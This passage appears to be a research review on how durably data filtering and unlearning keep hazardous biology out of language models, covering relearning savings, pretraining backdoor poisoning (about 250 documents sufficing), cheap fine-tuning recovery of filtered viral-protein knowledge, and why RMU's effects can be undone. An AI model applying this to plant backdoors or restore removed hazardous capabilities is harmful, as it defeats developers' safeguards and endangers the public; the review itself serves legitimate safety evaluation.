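| 5 | 0.059 | 0.443 | 17.99 | 18 |
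| 6 | 0.053 | 0.448 | 18.05 | 19 |
| 50 | 0.0005 | 0.499 | 18.56 | 19 |
| 99 (harmful example first) | 0.000003 | 0.500 | 18.56 | 19 |
| Never exposed | 0 | 0.500 | 18.56 | 19 |

Because the two step sizes are equal, a model that trains on the harmful example last has already taken the attacker's first step, which saves the attacker exactly one step. If six safe steps follow the example, the attacker needs as many whole steps as with a model that never saw it. An example at the very beginning of training saves less than a ten-thousandth of a step, even though the sign of the weight still gives the answer. A trace of hazardous text in a model's weights therefore does not prove that the model will relearn the subject faster.

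The researchers used only one harmful example, but the same arithmetic applies to larger numbers. However many harmful examples the model trains on in a row, the weight can't pass 1, and k safe steps then reduce it to at most 0.9^k. The heaviest possible exposure therefore saves the attacker about four steps if ten safe steps follow, and about a twentieth of a step if fifty follow. In this model, the number of safe steps since the exposure soon matters far more than the number of harmful examples.

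A one-weight model is a poor guide to a deep network, however, because every fine-tuning step closes the same fraction of the remaining distance, so earlier training can change where the attack starts but not how fast it goes. A two-weight example from the same paper removes this restriction. The model predicts a·b·x, where x is +1 or −1 and the correct answer is x. When a = 0, the model always outputs zero, whatever the value of b. If b = 1, one fine-tuning step of size 1 moves a to 1 and makes every answer correct. If b = 0, the slope of the error is zero for both weights, so fine-tuning changes neither.

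If early exposure had set b to 1 and later training had returned only a to zero, no test of the model's outputs would reveal the exposure, yet relearning would take a single step. Whether a trace can be detected therefore doesn't show how useful it would be to an attacker, and the only way to find that out is to measure relearning.

### Moving a block of training data

In the Pythia-160M experiments mentioned earlier, Rosati and colleagues started from the finished model and varied the position of a fixed block of target data in a stream of general web text, for two different tasks.

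In one experiment, models were tested on sorting news articles into four topics. The training stream had 10,500 steps of general text and a target block of 2,000 steps. The researchers tried the block at 31 positions, with five runs at each. The attack kept the model frozen and trained only a new classifier on top of it until the error fell to 1.0. This was an easy threshold, since guessing evenly among four topics gives an error of about 1.39. Recovery time dropped sharply when the block came near the end of the stream.

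In the other experiment, the model had to turn structured data into sentences, and the attack could change every weight. Recovery time again tended to fall as the block moved later, but the clearest change was a smaller dip about two-thirds of the way through.

The news result resembles the one-weight model, in which recent exposure helps and older exposure soon makes no difference. But the paper describes no model trained without the target block, so it's unclear whether the earliest blocks left any lasting advantage. The exposure also came after Pythia's pretraining, so it was early only relative to the text that followed.

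A separate test in the paper did include such a control. The researchers trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to classify news and then removed its ability to recognise two of the topics. The model took about 252 steps to recover the ability, while one with random weights failed to learn it in 1,000. A pretrained BERT-Tiny that had never trained on the news task needed only about 75 steps. General pretraining was therefore enough to explain fast learning, which could be mistaken for a memory of the removed topics if the only comparison were with random weights.

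The control was not well matched, because it classified the other two topics correctly 34% of the time, compared with 96% for the model it was meant to match. It shows that fast recovery is poor evidence that the removed ability survived, but it can't show how much of that ability did survive.

### A forgotten language

The clearest measurement of savings (faster relearning) after long forgetting comes from speech recognition. People adopted abroad as small children often lose their first language completely, yet they relearn its sounds faster than other people learn them. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested whether neural networks do the same. They trained models with 109 million parameters on about 1,000 hours of recorded speech in one language, then abruptly switched the training to another language.

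In the main example, a speech recognition model was trained on German for 8,400 updates and then on French only. At the end of the German training, it got 13.8% of German words wrong. To track its German after that, the researchers connected its changing audio-processing layers to the original German output layers. Within 4,000 updates of French training, accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word fell to 25.9%. Scrambled audio gave 25.4%, so the model's processing of German speech had become almost useless to the German output layers. Its accuracy in French eventually reached 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a model trained only on French.

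The researchers then looked for traces of German in the model's layers. They froze the weights and trained a linear probe on each of the 12 audio-processing layers to identify individual speech sounds. Probes on the formerly German model did better than those on the French-only model in layers 1 to 4, slightly better in layers 5 to 8, and no better above that. The researchers also measured how similarly two models arranged the same 500 German recordings. In the lowest four layers, the formerly German model was still slightly more similar to a German model than a French-only model was. This similarity stopped shrinking after about 15,000 updates in French.

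Part of the trace was not specific to German. Models that had started with English also showed an advantage with German sounds in the lowest layers, presumably because the two languages are closely related. The similarity measure couldn't separate the effect of German from that of English.

The models did differ in the relearning test. Those that had once known the language reached 70% accuracy in German in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only models and 12.8% fewer than the models that had started with English. These figures imply that starting with English reduced the number of steps by less than 2% compared with French alone, so almost all of the reduction came from the early exposure to German itself.

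The researchers swapped groups of layers between models previously trained on German and models trained only on French to locate the advantage. The gap in relearning speed narrowed most when they swapped the lowest four layers. The swaps are better evidence than the probes because they link the trace to faster relearning.

Plantinga and colleagues kept the learning rate constant once it had reached its peak, so later updates could overwrite German as easily as earlier ones had established it. Most language models finish pretraining at a much lower rate, which could better preserve traces of early data. The savings of about a seventh might therefore be larger in models trained the usual way.

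The researchers' explanation of what survives gives a better reason to expect smaller savings for hazardous biology. They argue that low-level features survive because everything above depends on them, while later training can more easily overwrite higher-level knowledge. They predict weaker traces of grammar and vocabulary, though they did not test either separately. A fact about a particular virus is more like vocabulary than like the sounds of a language, because removing it would disturb little else in the model.

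### Savings on individual facts

For facts, the control has to rule out familiarity with the subject's name, the answer word or the form of the question, any of which might help a model relearn a fact quickly without having retained it. To do this, Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, invented 576 facts and gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 different histories with each. The table shows the histories for one fact, that the element of an imaginary entity called Myrorak is "zoridium".

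| History | What the model trained on | What it could retain |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium; Myrorak's registry code | The fact itself |
| Control | Myrorak's registry code; another entity's element is zoridium | The name and the answer word, but no link between them |
| Wrong | Myrorak's element is queltrium; Myrorak's registry code | Practice with the question, but a false answer |

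Each fact's history varied between runs, so that no history would have an advantage from easier facts. All the models then trained on about 3,000 new facts without repeating the old ones. At a point chosen in advance, Zhou copied each model several times and taught each copy one of the original facts again.

Zhou measured knowledge by the log-odds of the correct answer, L = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that answer among eight candidates. The gain after u relearning steps is g(u) = L(u) − L(0). Savings are the gain on the learned facts minus the gain on the controls, averaged over steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Subtracting L(0) matters because the learned facts had not been completely forgotten, and the odds of a correct answer were still about one and a half times as high for them as for the controls.

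Savings averaged 0.177, meaning that the odds of the correct answer rose about 19% more for the learned facts. The effect appeared in all three runs and remained after a statistical adjustment for knowledge still in the model. The wrong history gave no such advantage over the control, so practice with the question doesn't seem to explain the effect.

Previously learned facts took about 0.69 fewer steps to learn than new facts, which took just under four, a reduction of about 18%. Steps were counted until a fact reached a fixed probability of 90%, so the reduction includes the effect of the previously learned facts' better starting point. It is therefore a reasonable measure of an attacker's advantage but a less pure measure of hidden memory. The advantage was greatest after about two steps and had almost disappeared by step 16, when both groups of facts were nearly fully learned.

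Savings hardly changed between steps 50 and 250 of training on new facts, although the model's answers to the old questions got worse and then partly recovered. How much a model appears to have forgotten is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it will relearn. But 250 steps of fine-tuning is very short compared with the rest of a pretraining run. The model had also trained on the old facts until it answered at least 90% of them correctly, which is much more concentrated exposure than most facts get in web text.

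Zhou tried to produce complete forgetting by teaching wrong answers at a higher learning rate. This brought the learned facts almost level with the controls, but only by ruining the model's general ability to predict text. The evidence on facts therefore covers recent, partly forgotten exposure, unlike the speech study, which covers older exposure that seemed entirely forgotten.

### Text confined to one quarter of pretraining

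Full pretraining runs with text inserted at known times show how much a model's retention of a text depends on how long ago the model was trained on it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and added book passages, invented biographies and test questions. They randomly chose how often each text appeared, from never to 256 times. The copies together made up only 0.08% of the training tokens. In four of the models, they added the texts only during a single quarter of the run.

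When the texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them by any of the team's tests. Checkpoints from during the run show that models could memorise such texts and then forget them. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more of them than one trained on them throughout. That difference may partly reflect concentration rather than timing, since the same copies were packed into a quarter of the time. Concentration does not affect the comparison between the first and last quarters, because it was the same in both.

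Models also memorised a text more strongly when the training set contained more copies of it, and less strongly when the same number of copies appeared in a training set five times as large. Among models trained on 500 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised texts after fewer repetitions than the 1-billion-parameter model.

Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early in training. This is sensible if the concern is a model reciting private details to its users. It is riskier for models with open weights, because the tests covered only what the model could produce at release. The team treats its results as lower limits on what a model has memorised. Forgotten text can also become accessible again without anyone intending it. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that email addresses a model had stopped reproducing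 sometimes reappeared when later training text shared short sequences of tokens with them.

### Poisoned documents

Research on data poisoning similarly examines whether planted behaviour survives later training. An attacker adds documents to the training data to teach the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The developer then continues training on clean text, much as they would after introducing a filter late in training.

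A model can learn a backdoor from surprisingly few documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents spread throughout. Every model learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase when the data contained 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

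This seems to conflict with the finding by Wei and colleagues that a larger training set weakens memory. The results may differ partly because Souly and colleagues mostly enlarged the models along with the data, and larger models learn from fewer examples. The kind of material probably matters as well, since all 250 documents teach the same response to the same rare trigger, and nothing in ordinary text contradicts it. Hazardous biology consists of many separate facts, so the result for 250 documents doesn't show how much of it a filter can safely miss.

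To see how long a backdoor lasts, the team resumed training Pythia-6.9B from the middle of its original run and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, which slowly weakened the backdoor. How quickly it weakened depended on how the poison had been mixed with other text. In another test, with five poisoned batches close to the end of the run, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered it by about the same amount. This is far slower than the exponential fading in the one-weight model.

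Even 1,700 steps is about 1% of Pythia's pretraining, so these tests cover only recent exposure. They also show that the content of the later training matters. The backdoor almost never worked after training on up to 2,000 German questions answered in English, which directly oppose the planted behaviour. General web text hardly opposes that behaviour, and filtered annealing data likewise hardly opposes knowledge of viruses.

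Backdoors can also survive post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned a backdoor in pretraining and then went through clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. After each stage, the larger model performed the planted behaviour at least once in 32 attempts for about 92% of cases with one type of trigger, and for 10% to 14% with a rarer trigger. The base models rarely showed the behaviour, because they hadn't yet learned the chat format in which it appears. Poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on general tests.

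Other evidence suggests that whether a behaviour survives later training depends on what the behaviour is. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes earlier work by Zhang and colleagues in which several kinds of backdoor often persisted through post-training, including one whose examples made up just 0.001% of the pretraining data. Souly and colleagues point out that backdoors for bypassing refusals mostly did not persist in that work. Refusal training directly opposes those backdoors, so this finding agrees with Souly and colleagues' own result for German.

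One of their fine-tuning experiments hints at something closer to savings. Twenty poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model if they came before the clean examples, but not if they came after. The clean training apparently made the backdoor harder to learn without fully erasing one that was already there. The researchers have no good explanation for this, and elsewhere in the paper they describe poisoning at the start of fine-tuning as mostly ineffective. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

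### Critical periods

Early exposure might also matter because a model learns differently early in training. If networks have a critical period, a subject first introduced after it should be harder to learn. This would help a developer who filtered from the start, because an attacker would be teaching the subject after that period had ended.

*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) reports such an effect in language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. For the first half of training, the models read either English or other material, such as code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, they all read mostly English. At every size, the models that began with other material ended with higher error on English.

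The comparison is confounded because the models that began with English were also trained on about twice as much of it. The researchers reply that each half was long enough for the models to learn most of what they could. That makes the difference in quantity less worrying but doesn't remove it.

In one experiment, small image-recognition networks trained on randomly labelled images before the real task. Narrow networks never fully recovered, while sufficiently wide ones did almost as well as networks that had started with the real task. A large language model might likewise have enough spare capacity to learn an excluded subject late. The language experiments can't settle this, because the larger models also got more data.

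The poisoning results are evidence against a strong critical period for learning something new. Souly and colleagues introduced the same poisoned batches to Pythia-6.9B after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps, using the same learning rate. Each time, the model learned the backdoor after about four batches. A simple behaviour may be too easy to learn to reveal a loss of flexibility, but the model could still learn quickly at the end of pretraining.

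Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, found no clear critical period when they varied when speech models began a second language or stopped hearing the first. Models that started the second language later tended to distinguish its sounds better. This is compatible with the savings found by Plantinga and colleagues, because a model that has lost a language can learn new ones without trouble and still relearn the lost one faster.

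Early training may have its most lasting effects on general skills. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compared models that were trained on abstract data before, during or after ordinary language pretraining and then fine-tuned to answer questions. The abstract data helped most when it came first, helped less in the middle of pretraining, and gave no average improvement afterwards. The models that got it first were then trained on a great deal of ordinary text, so they must have gained something that later training kept using.

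### What dose and age mean for exclusion

The results suggest that models lose the ability to produce old material much more completely than the ability to relearn it. Text from the first quarter of pretraining can disappear from a model's outputs, but speech models that seemed to have lost their first language still relearned it somewhat faster than models that had never known it. Where researchers have compared relearning with a suitable control, the advantage was about 13% to 18%.

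Savings of that size would help an attacker only modestly if they applied to hazardous biology. A model that had been exposed and had then forgotten would need about 850 steps to reach a level of knowledge that a never-exposed model reached in 1,000. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that their filtered models withstood more than ten times as many steps as the circuit-broken ones. A late filter that caused real forgetting could therefore keep most of the durability of filtering throughout training. But the savings were measured in a 109-million-parameter speech model over a few hundred steps of fine-tuning on invented facts, so the figure for a large language model could be very different.

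More early training doesn't always leave a stronger trace. Most of the speech models kept the strongest trace after 5,000 to 6,700 updates in the first language, and a slightly weaker one after 8,400. This could be because longer training produces more specialised features that training on the next language has to replace, though the researchers didn't test that explanation. For facts and passages, more repetition clearly makes a model better at producing them, but no one has measured how it affects the speed of relearning after the model has forgotten them.

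A base model trained on unfiltered data is also a harder case than most of these studies cover, because its exposure is substantial and recent. The unfiltered Deep Ignorance model was trained on hazardous text throughout pretraining, up to the start of annealing, and a filter applied from then on would leave only 50 billion tokens in which to forget it. In the *Hubble* model exposed in the first quarter, 75 billion tokens followed the last inserted text, and the inserted texts were a far smaller share of the data. The *Hubble* model's forgetting is better evidence about material that a developer stopped using early in a run than about a filter applied at the end.

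Savings in large models are hard to measure, partly because they may be so small. Rescaling experiments by Rosati and colleagues suggest that two separately trained models could differ by the same amount just because their weights take different forms. Plantinga and colleagues reduced this problem by training at least three models for each language history.

The *Hubble* models offer a cheaper solution. The team chose at random which texts to leave out of training, so those texts can serve as a control within each model. Researchers could take copies of the model exposed in the first quarter of training and teach some of them biographies that had appeared 256 times, and others biographies that had been left out. All the copies would start from identical weights, so differences in starting weights couldn't favour either group. If the old biographies took as long to learn as the new ones, early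 exposure to specific facts would have left an attacker nothing to exploit, at least in a model of that size.

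## Data excluded early and readmitted later

A developer may filter pretraining data thoroughly and still let the excluded subject back in later. The annealing data may come from unfiltered sources, or a customer may fine-tune the finished model on their own documents. No one appears to have tested this schedule with hazardous text, but two studies from late 2026 tested it with a programming language and with viral proteins.

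### Rust held back for 15,000 steps

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models for 15,000 steps on about 3.9 billion tokens of general text, 0.22% of which was in the programming language Rust. One model trained on all of the text. For the other, the researchers filtered out most documents containing Rust but deliberately kept about 3% of the Rust, so this model trained on roughly 259,000 Rust tokens instead of 8.7 million. They then trained both models on another 500 million tokens of unfiltered text that was new to both, without changing the learning rate.

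The first measure was term accuracy, which is how often a model's top guess was right for tokens that require some knowledge of Rust. When Rust data was readmitted, the filtered model scored 51.7% and the unfiltered model 76.4%. The table compares how long the filtered model took to close this gap with how long the unfiltered model had taken to reach the same accuracy from the start of training.

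| Share of the gap closed | Filtered model, tokens after the return | Rust tokens among them (approximate) | Unfiltered model, tokens from the start | Ratio of tokens | Ratio of all Rust tokens ever read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 9.4 million | 21,000 | 450 million | 2.1% | 28% |
| Three quarters | 40 million | 89,000 | 1.20 billion | 3.4% | 13% |
| Nine tenths | 341 million | 757,000 | 2.59 billion | 13.2% | 18% |

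The last column is the fairer comparison because it includes the Rust that the filtered model had trained on earlier. At the halfway point, that earlier Rust made up more than nine tenths of the model's total. Even with it counted, the filtered model needed only 13% to 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model to reach the same accuracy. Marosi and Antal's explanation is that general progress substitutes for text on the subject. A model that has already learned a lot from other text, presumably including other programming languages, has less left to learn about Rust.

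The filtered model took longer to catch up at writing working programs. The researchers gave both models 212 Rust functions to write, with ten attempts at each. When Rust returned to the training data, 17.6% of the filtered model's attempts compiled, compared with 44.7% of the unfiltered model's. After the 500 million further tokens, 37.4% of the filtered model's attempts and 41.1% of the unfiltered model's compiled, a difference that could be due to chance.

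Most of that improvement came late. After 63 million tokens, the filtered model had closed more than three quarters of the gap in next-token accuracy, but only 16.8% of its attempts compiled, slightly fewer than at the start. The share that compiled reached 20.0% after 126 million tokens and 28.5% after 252 million. Closing about three quarters of the original gap in compiling took roughly twelve times as much training as closing three quarters of the gap in accuracy. A test of next-token prediction alone would have suggested that the filter's effect had been reversed long before the model could write Rust nearly as well as its counterpart.

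However, the unfiltered model was a weak baseline. It had trained on about half a token per parameter, compared with about 80 for the Deep Ignorance models, and only 7.3% of its programs passed the hidden tests. Each version was also trained only once.

### What the rest of the training text contributes

The leaked 3% can't explain all of the fast return. Marosi and Antal also trained twelve models with 20 million to 300 million parameters, each without any of the documents labelled as astronomy, Rust or Chinese. They then trained these models on unfiltered text for 300 steps, or about 79 million tokens. Eleven of the twelve closed half of the accuracy gap with 1.9% to 7.5% of the text on the subject that an unfiltered model had needed, and this share showed no trend with model size. But only one closed three quarters of the gap within the 300 steps, so the fast recovery was mostly limited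 to the first part of the gap.

A better-trained model might simply learn anything faster. To check this, the researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on text that included country capitals, but removed the capitals from the training targets, so the models read them without being trained to predict them. In each of two runs, they restored the targets at six different points in training.

From the last of these points, the models reached the chosen level with 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens a normally trained model needed from the start. From the fourth point, they needed 15% and 22%, and from the three earliest, they did not reach it within 592 million tokens. When the researchers gave each country another country's capital, learning the answers took 12 times as many tokens as learning the true ones from the last point, but only 1.3 times as many from the start. The earlier text had therefore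 prepared the models specifically for the true capitals.

A real filter would remove the sentences themselves, which might leave the model less prepared. Some chess experiments in the same study are closer to real filtering. The researchers trained small models only on games in which no king was ever in check, then showed them positions with a check. When only legal replies were compared, these models ranked the move actually played highest in 65% to 68% of positions, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on all games. However, they gave only about half of their probability to legal moves. They could pick out good replies but hadn't learned that a check must be answered. A model trained on ordinary virology may likewise have most of the background for the excluded subject and lack only a small part.

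Marosi and Antal summarise the cost of a return with a formula fitted to chess, web text and a text notation for molecules:

cost ≈ 10^(−0.53 + 0.97x)

The formula gives the tokens needed to reach the target score after the data returns, as a share of the tokens needed from the start. In it, x is the log-odds of the target score minus the log-odds of the score a normally trained model would have at the same stage of general progress. The formula applies once the normally trained model has reached the target, so x is zero or negative. If the target is 60% and a normally trained model would also score 60%, x is 0 and the filtered model needs about 30% of the original tokens. If the normally trained model would score 80%, x is −0.98 and the share falls to 3.3%. At 92%, it falls to 0.3%. The filtered model's own score could stay near zero throughout the period before the data returns.

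The fit is rough, and the training needed to learn the returned data fell less steeply for molecules than for chess or web text. Among models that scored near the minimum when the data returned, x correctly predicted which of two returns would need less training 85% of the time, compared with 53% for the models' scores. A low score at release is therefore almost no guide to how much training a filtered model will withstand.

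### When the filter leaks, or starts late

The chess experiments also suggest that a small leak matters more the longer a model trains. If a filter lets through a fraction f of a skill's examples, the odds of a correct answer are proportional to f + τ, where τ is the contribution of the rest of the training text. In chess, τ fell from about 0.15 early in training to about 0.015 later, because the skill's own examples became relatively more useful. A 3% leak would raise f + τ from 0.15 to 0.18 early on, increasing the odds by a fifth, but from 0.015 to 0.045 later, tripling them. After the data returned, small chess models that had trained on 3% of the examples needed a quarter as much training as models that had trained on none. The formula worked well for chess and capitals but needed adjustments for other skills.

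One experiment on molecules is especially relevant to filtering only the last stage of training. The models learned a notation in which matching digits mark where a ring of atoms closes. The researchers trained some models on these digits, then removed the digits from the training targets for the last sixth or seventh of the run. The probability these models gave to the correct digit fell from at least 86% to 4% or less, so the skill seemed to be gone. But starting from the same score, models that had never trained on the digits needed 5.6 to 7.9 times as many tokens to learn them as these models needed to relearn them.

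This is a far larger advantage than the 13% to 18% that Plantinga and colleagues and Zhou measured for a forgotten language and invented facts. The molecule models had trained on the skill for most of the run and stopped only recently, as a base model would have if its developer filtered only the annealing data. But they were tiny, with 10 million to 24 million parameters, and they relearned a notation rule rather than facts about a virus. The previously trained models also relearned it within one to three steps, so the ratios are imprecise. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that late filtering would be nearly as durable as filtering throughout, even if it removed the knowledge from a model's answers.

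### Viral proteins

Protein language models train on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and learn to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the sequence. Biologists use these models to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers of several such models have left viral sequences out of the training data so that the models can't easily help someone design a more dangerous virus.

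Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested how long this safeguard lasts. They trained models of five sizes on about 315 billion tokens each, following the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models. One filter removed all viral proteins, which made up 0.9% of the sequences. A stricter filter also removed similar proteins from other organisms, bringing the total removed to 4.8%.

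The table's two middle columns compare models trained without viral proteins to models of the same size trained on unfiltered data. The first shows the added error in predicting hidden amino acids. The second shows the change in the correlation (measured from −1 to 1) between the models' predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements. The last column gives the computation, in exaFLOPs (units of 10^18 arithmetic operations), needed to undo the stricter filter for the group of viral proteins that required the most.

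| Parameters | Added error on viral proteins | Change in correlation for viral mutations | Computation to recover, exaFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | Under 0.04 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | Under 0.04 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | 0.29–0.44 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | 4.1–4.6 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | 14–24 |

Filtering raised the error on viral proteins more in larger models, because larger unfiltered models had learned more about viruses. It barely changed the error on other proteins at any size. The added error varied widely among viruses. In the 3-billion-parameter model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the added error among the families with enough test sequences. The unfiltered model had predicted retroviruses best. In the 650-million-parameter model, filtering added only 0.008 to the error on influenza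 A.

To readmit the data, the researchers fine-tuned each filtered model on the removed viral sequences for 5,000 steps, or 1.31 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the pretraining total. Every model reached its unfiltered counterpart's average performance within those 5,000 steps. The researchers estimate that fine-tuning the largest model costs $47 to $79 in rented computing. The estimate excludes the work of finding the sequences, but most are already public.

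The proteins of most concern took less compute to recover than the slowest group in the table. At 650 million parameters, proteins from dangerous pathogens on official control lists took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, and those from other human viruses took at most 0.6.

The recovered model performed about as well as the unfiltered one. At 3 billion parameters, it predicted the effects of viral mutations slightly better on average, though the difference could be due to chance. After the researchers trained both models on laboratory measurements, the models' average correlations differed by at most 0.001 for viral proteins and 0.005 for others. Each recovered model fell more than 0.05 short of the unfiltered model on at most two of 45 sets of viral measurements, and the largest shortfall was 0.136.

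This comparison slightly favours the recovered model, because the unfiltered one didn't get the extra training on viral sequences. By the time the 650-million-parameter model had recovered on viral proteins, the extra training had also raised its error on non-viral ones by 0.011 to 0.026.

The researchers also fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, 63% of the way to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. But the same training improved the unfiltered model too, so the gap shrank only from 0.116 to 0.091. Most of the apparent recovery came from learning the task, much as Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models seemed to regain medical knowledge because they had learned how research papers are written.

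The tokens needed for recovery rose with model size, whereas Rathi and Radford found that the share of pretraining needed to restore medical knowledge fell. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models learned faster per step but had a wider gap to close. Marosi and Antal's formula instead sets a fixed score as the target, which takes less training to reach as models improve. An attacker presumably needs a certain level of help, whether or not an unfiltered model could offer more, so the rising training requirements in the protein study are less reassuring than they look.

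### Annealing, continued pretraining and customers' data

The Rust experiment gives a rough idea of how unfiltered annealing could affect a filtered model. The annealing stage of the Deep Ignorance models was a tenth as long as the training before it. After Rust data had been back in training for the same relative length, about 390 million tokens, the Rust model had closed more than nine tenths of the accuracy gap and recovered much of its ability to write programs that compile. Olmo 3's annealing stage was shorter, at under 2% of pretraining. After a return of that relative length, the Rust model had closed more than three quarters of the accuracy gap but was no better at writing working programs than before the data returned. Annealing data may also contain a higher concentration of technical text than the Rust model received.

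Filtered models may learn hazardous biology much more slowly than Rust. The Rust model closed nine tenths of its gap with under 800,000 tokens of Rust, but the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues were still below the unfiltered baseline after 305 million tokens of biology papers.

Marosi and Antal point out that the biology attack was only 0.055% of pretraining, compared with 13% for Rust. This difference doesn't explain much, since the total amount of further training was similar and the biology models got hundreds of times more text on the subject. The learning rate is a more likely reason, because it was about 13 times higher in the Rust experiment. The kind of knowledge probably matters too, since a programming language is a compact set of rules that recur in every program.

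Annealing would remove at least one of these obstacles, because it usually starts at a high learning rate. By the earlier estimate, unfiltered annealing data for the Deep Ignorance models would contain around 4.7 billion flagged tokens, about 15 times as many as the whole attack used. A developer who has filtered the pretraining data would therefore take a large risk by leaving the annealing data unfiltered. The same applies to continued pretraining, which can be just as long.

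Some studies suggest that what a model misses in pretraining is hard to add later. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was pretrained only on error-free mathematical solutions and could not learn in post-training to correct its own mistakes. Even fine-tuning all its weights failed unless it lasted about as long as pretraining. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), adding reasoning data to pretraining improved results by 19% on average, and later fine-tuning could not fully make up for leaving it out, even with more data. But self-correction and reasoning are general skills, which a filter for hazardous biology is meant to leave intact. If models need less training to learn a missing subject as their general abilities improve, a filtered model that reasons well will be easier to teach the excluded biology.

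A customer's fine-tuning is usually much shorter than annealing, and what it restores probably depends on what the documents cover. In a chess experiment, Marosi and Antal trained a model on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which a player can't block with another piece. The probability the model assigned to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% in such positions, but that probability fell from 39% to 35% where blocking was the only legal reply. In the protein study, filtering out some virus families likewise had little effect on the models' performance on others. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on one family of viruses might therefore restore what the model lacks about that family and little else.

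Limiting fine-tuning to a small part of the model does little to keep an excluded skill out. Marosi and Antal restored the chess skill by training a single upper layer or small additions to the weights. This took 1.3 to 7.4 times as many tokens as fine-tuning the whole model, but still a small fraction of the tokens needed to teach the skill from the start.

Someone who has restored an excluded subject once may not need to repeat the work. The researchers saved the change in a chess model's weights caused by readmitting the excluded data, then added it to later checkpoints of the same run without any training. In 64-million-parameter models, a change equal to 1.5% of the size of the weights raised the probability of legal moves from 37–48% to 58–65%. It had no effect on models trained from a different random start. If the same were true of large language models, an attack on the first version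 released from a filtered run could also work on other versions from that run.

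## Removal after training is finished

A developer whose model has trained on hazardous text at every stage can still try to remove the knowledge before release. Circuit breaking did not durably remove it from the Deep Ignorance models. Developers can also use RMU, which Glarou and Jaggi applied to filtered models and which takes as little compute as circuit breaking. In two of the studies below, RMU took 250 and 1,000 short training steps, so it would be far more efficient than a new pretraining run if its effects lasted.

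### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the paper that introduced the WMDP-Bio questions, also introduced RMU. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, the model's internal activity, and hands it to the next layer. RMU changes this activity in one layer, usually near the middle. The developer takes these steps:

1. Keep an unchanged copy of the model for reference.
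2. Choose a random direction u and a length c, and keep both fixed.
3. Run hazardous text through the model and measure how far the activity in the chosen layer is from c·u.
4. Run harmless text, such as Wikipedia articles, through both copies and measure how far their activity differs.
5. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce both distances, then return to step 3.

The quantity to minimise is

L = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over hazardous tokens + α × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over harmless tokens

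where h(t) is the changing model's activity for token t, h₀(t) is the reference copy's activity, and α sets how strongly the method protects harmless text. Rathi and Radford and Shilov and colleagues both set α to 100. The developer updates only the chosen layer and the two layers before it. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, which has 32 layers, that leaves 29 as they were.

An earlier version of the method pushed the model's internal activity in a direction meant to represent ignorance. The developers calculated this direction by telling the model that it was a novice in a subject, then that it was an expert, and subtracting the activity in one case from the activity in the other. RMU's random direction has no such meaning, but it also brought scores on the hazardous questions down to nearly chance. Scores on general knowledge changed little overall, although the models lost much of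 their ordinary knowledge of virology and computer security.

### Why the knowledge can survive

If RMU succeeds completely, every hazardous token produces the same activity in the chosen layer. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) explains that the later layers then receive the same input for every hazardous question, so they have to respond to all of them alike. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) argues that the random activity also makes the model's next-token scores more random, which is why models treated with RMU give low-confidence or nonsensical answers.

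According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), the layers that RMU changes are very sensitive to keywords. Once these layers detect a hazardous concept, they distort the activations for every later token in the prompt.

RMU can do this without removing any facts from the model. In a simplified picture, the early layers work out which entry to look up in a table, and the later layers store the table. RMU makes the early layers point to the same useless entry for every hazardous question. The table remains intact, so anyone who repairs the early layers regains access to all of it.

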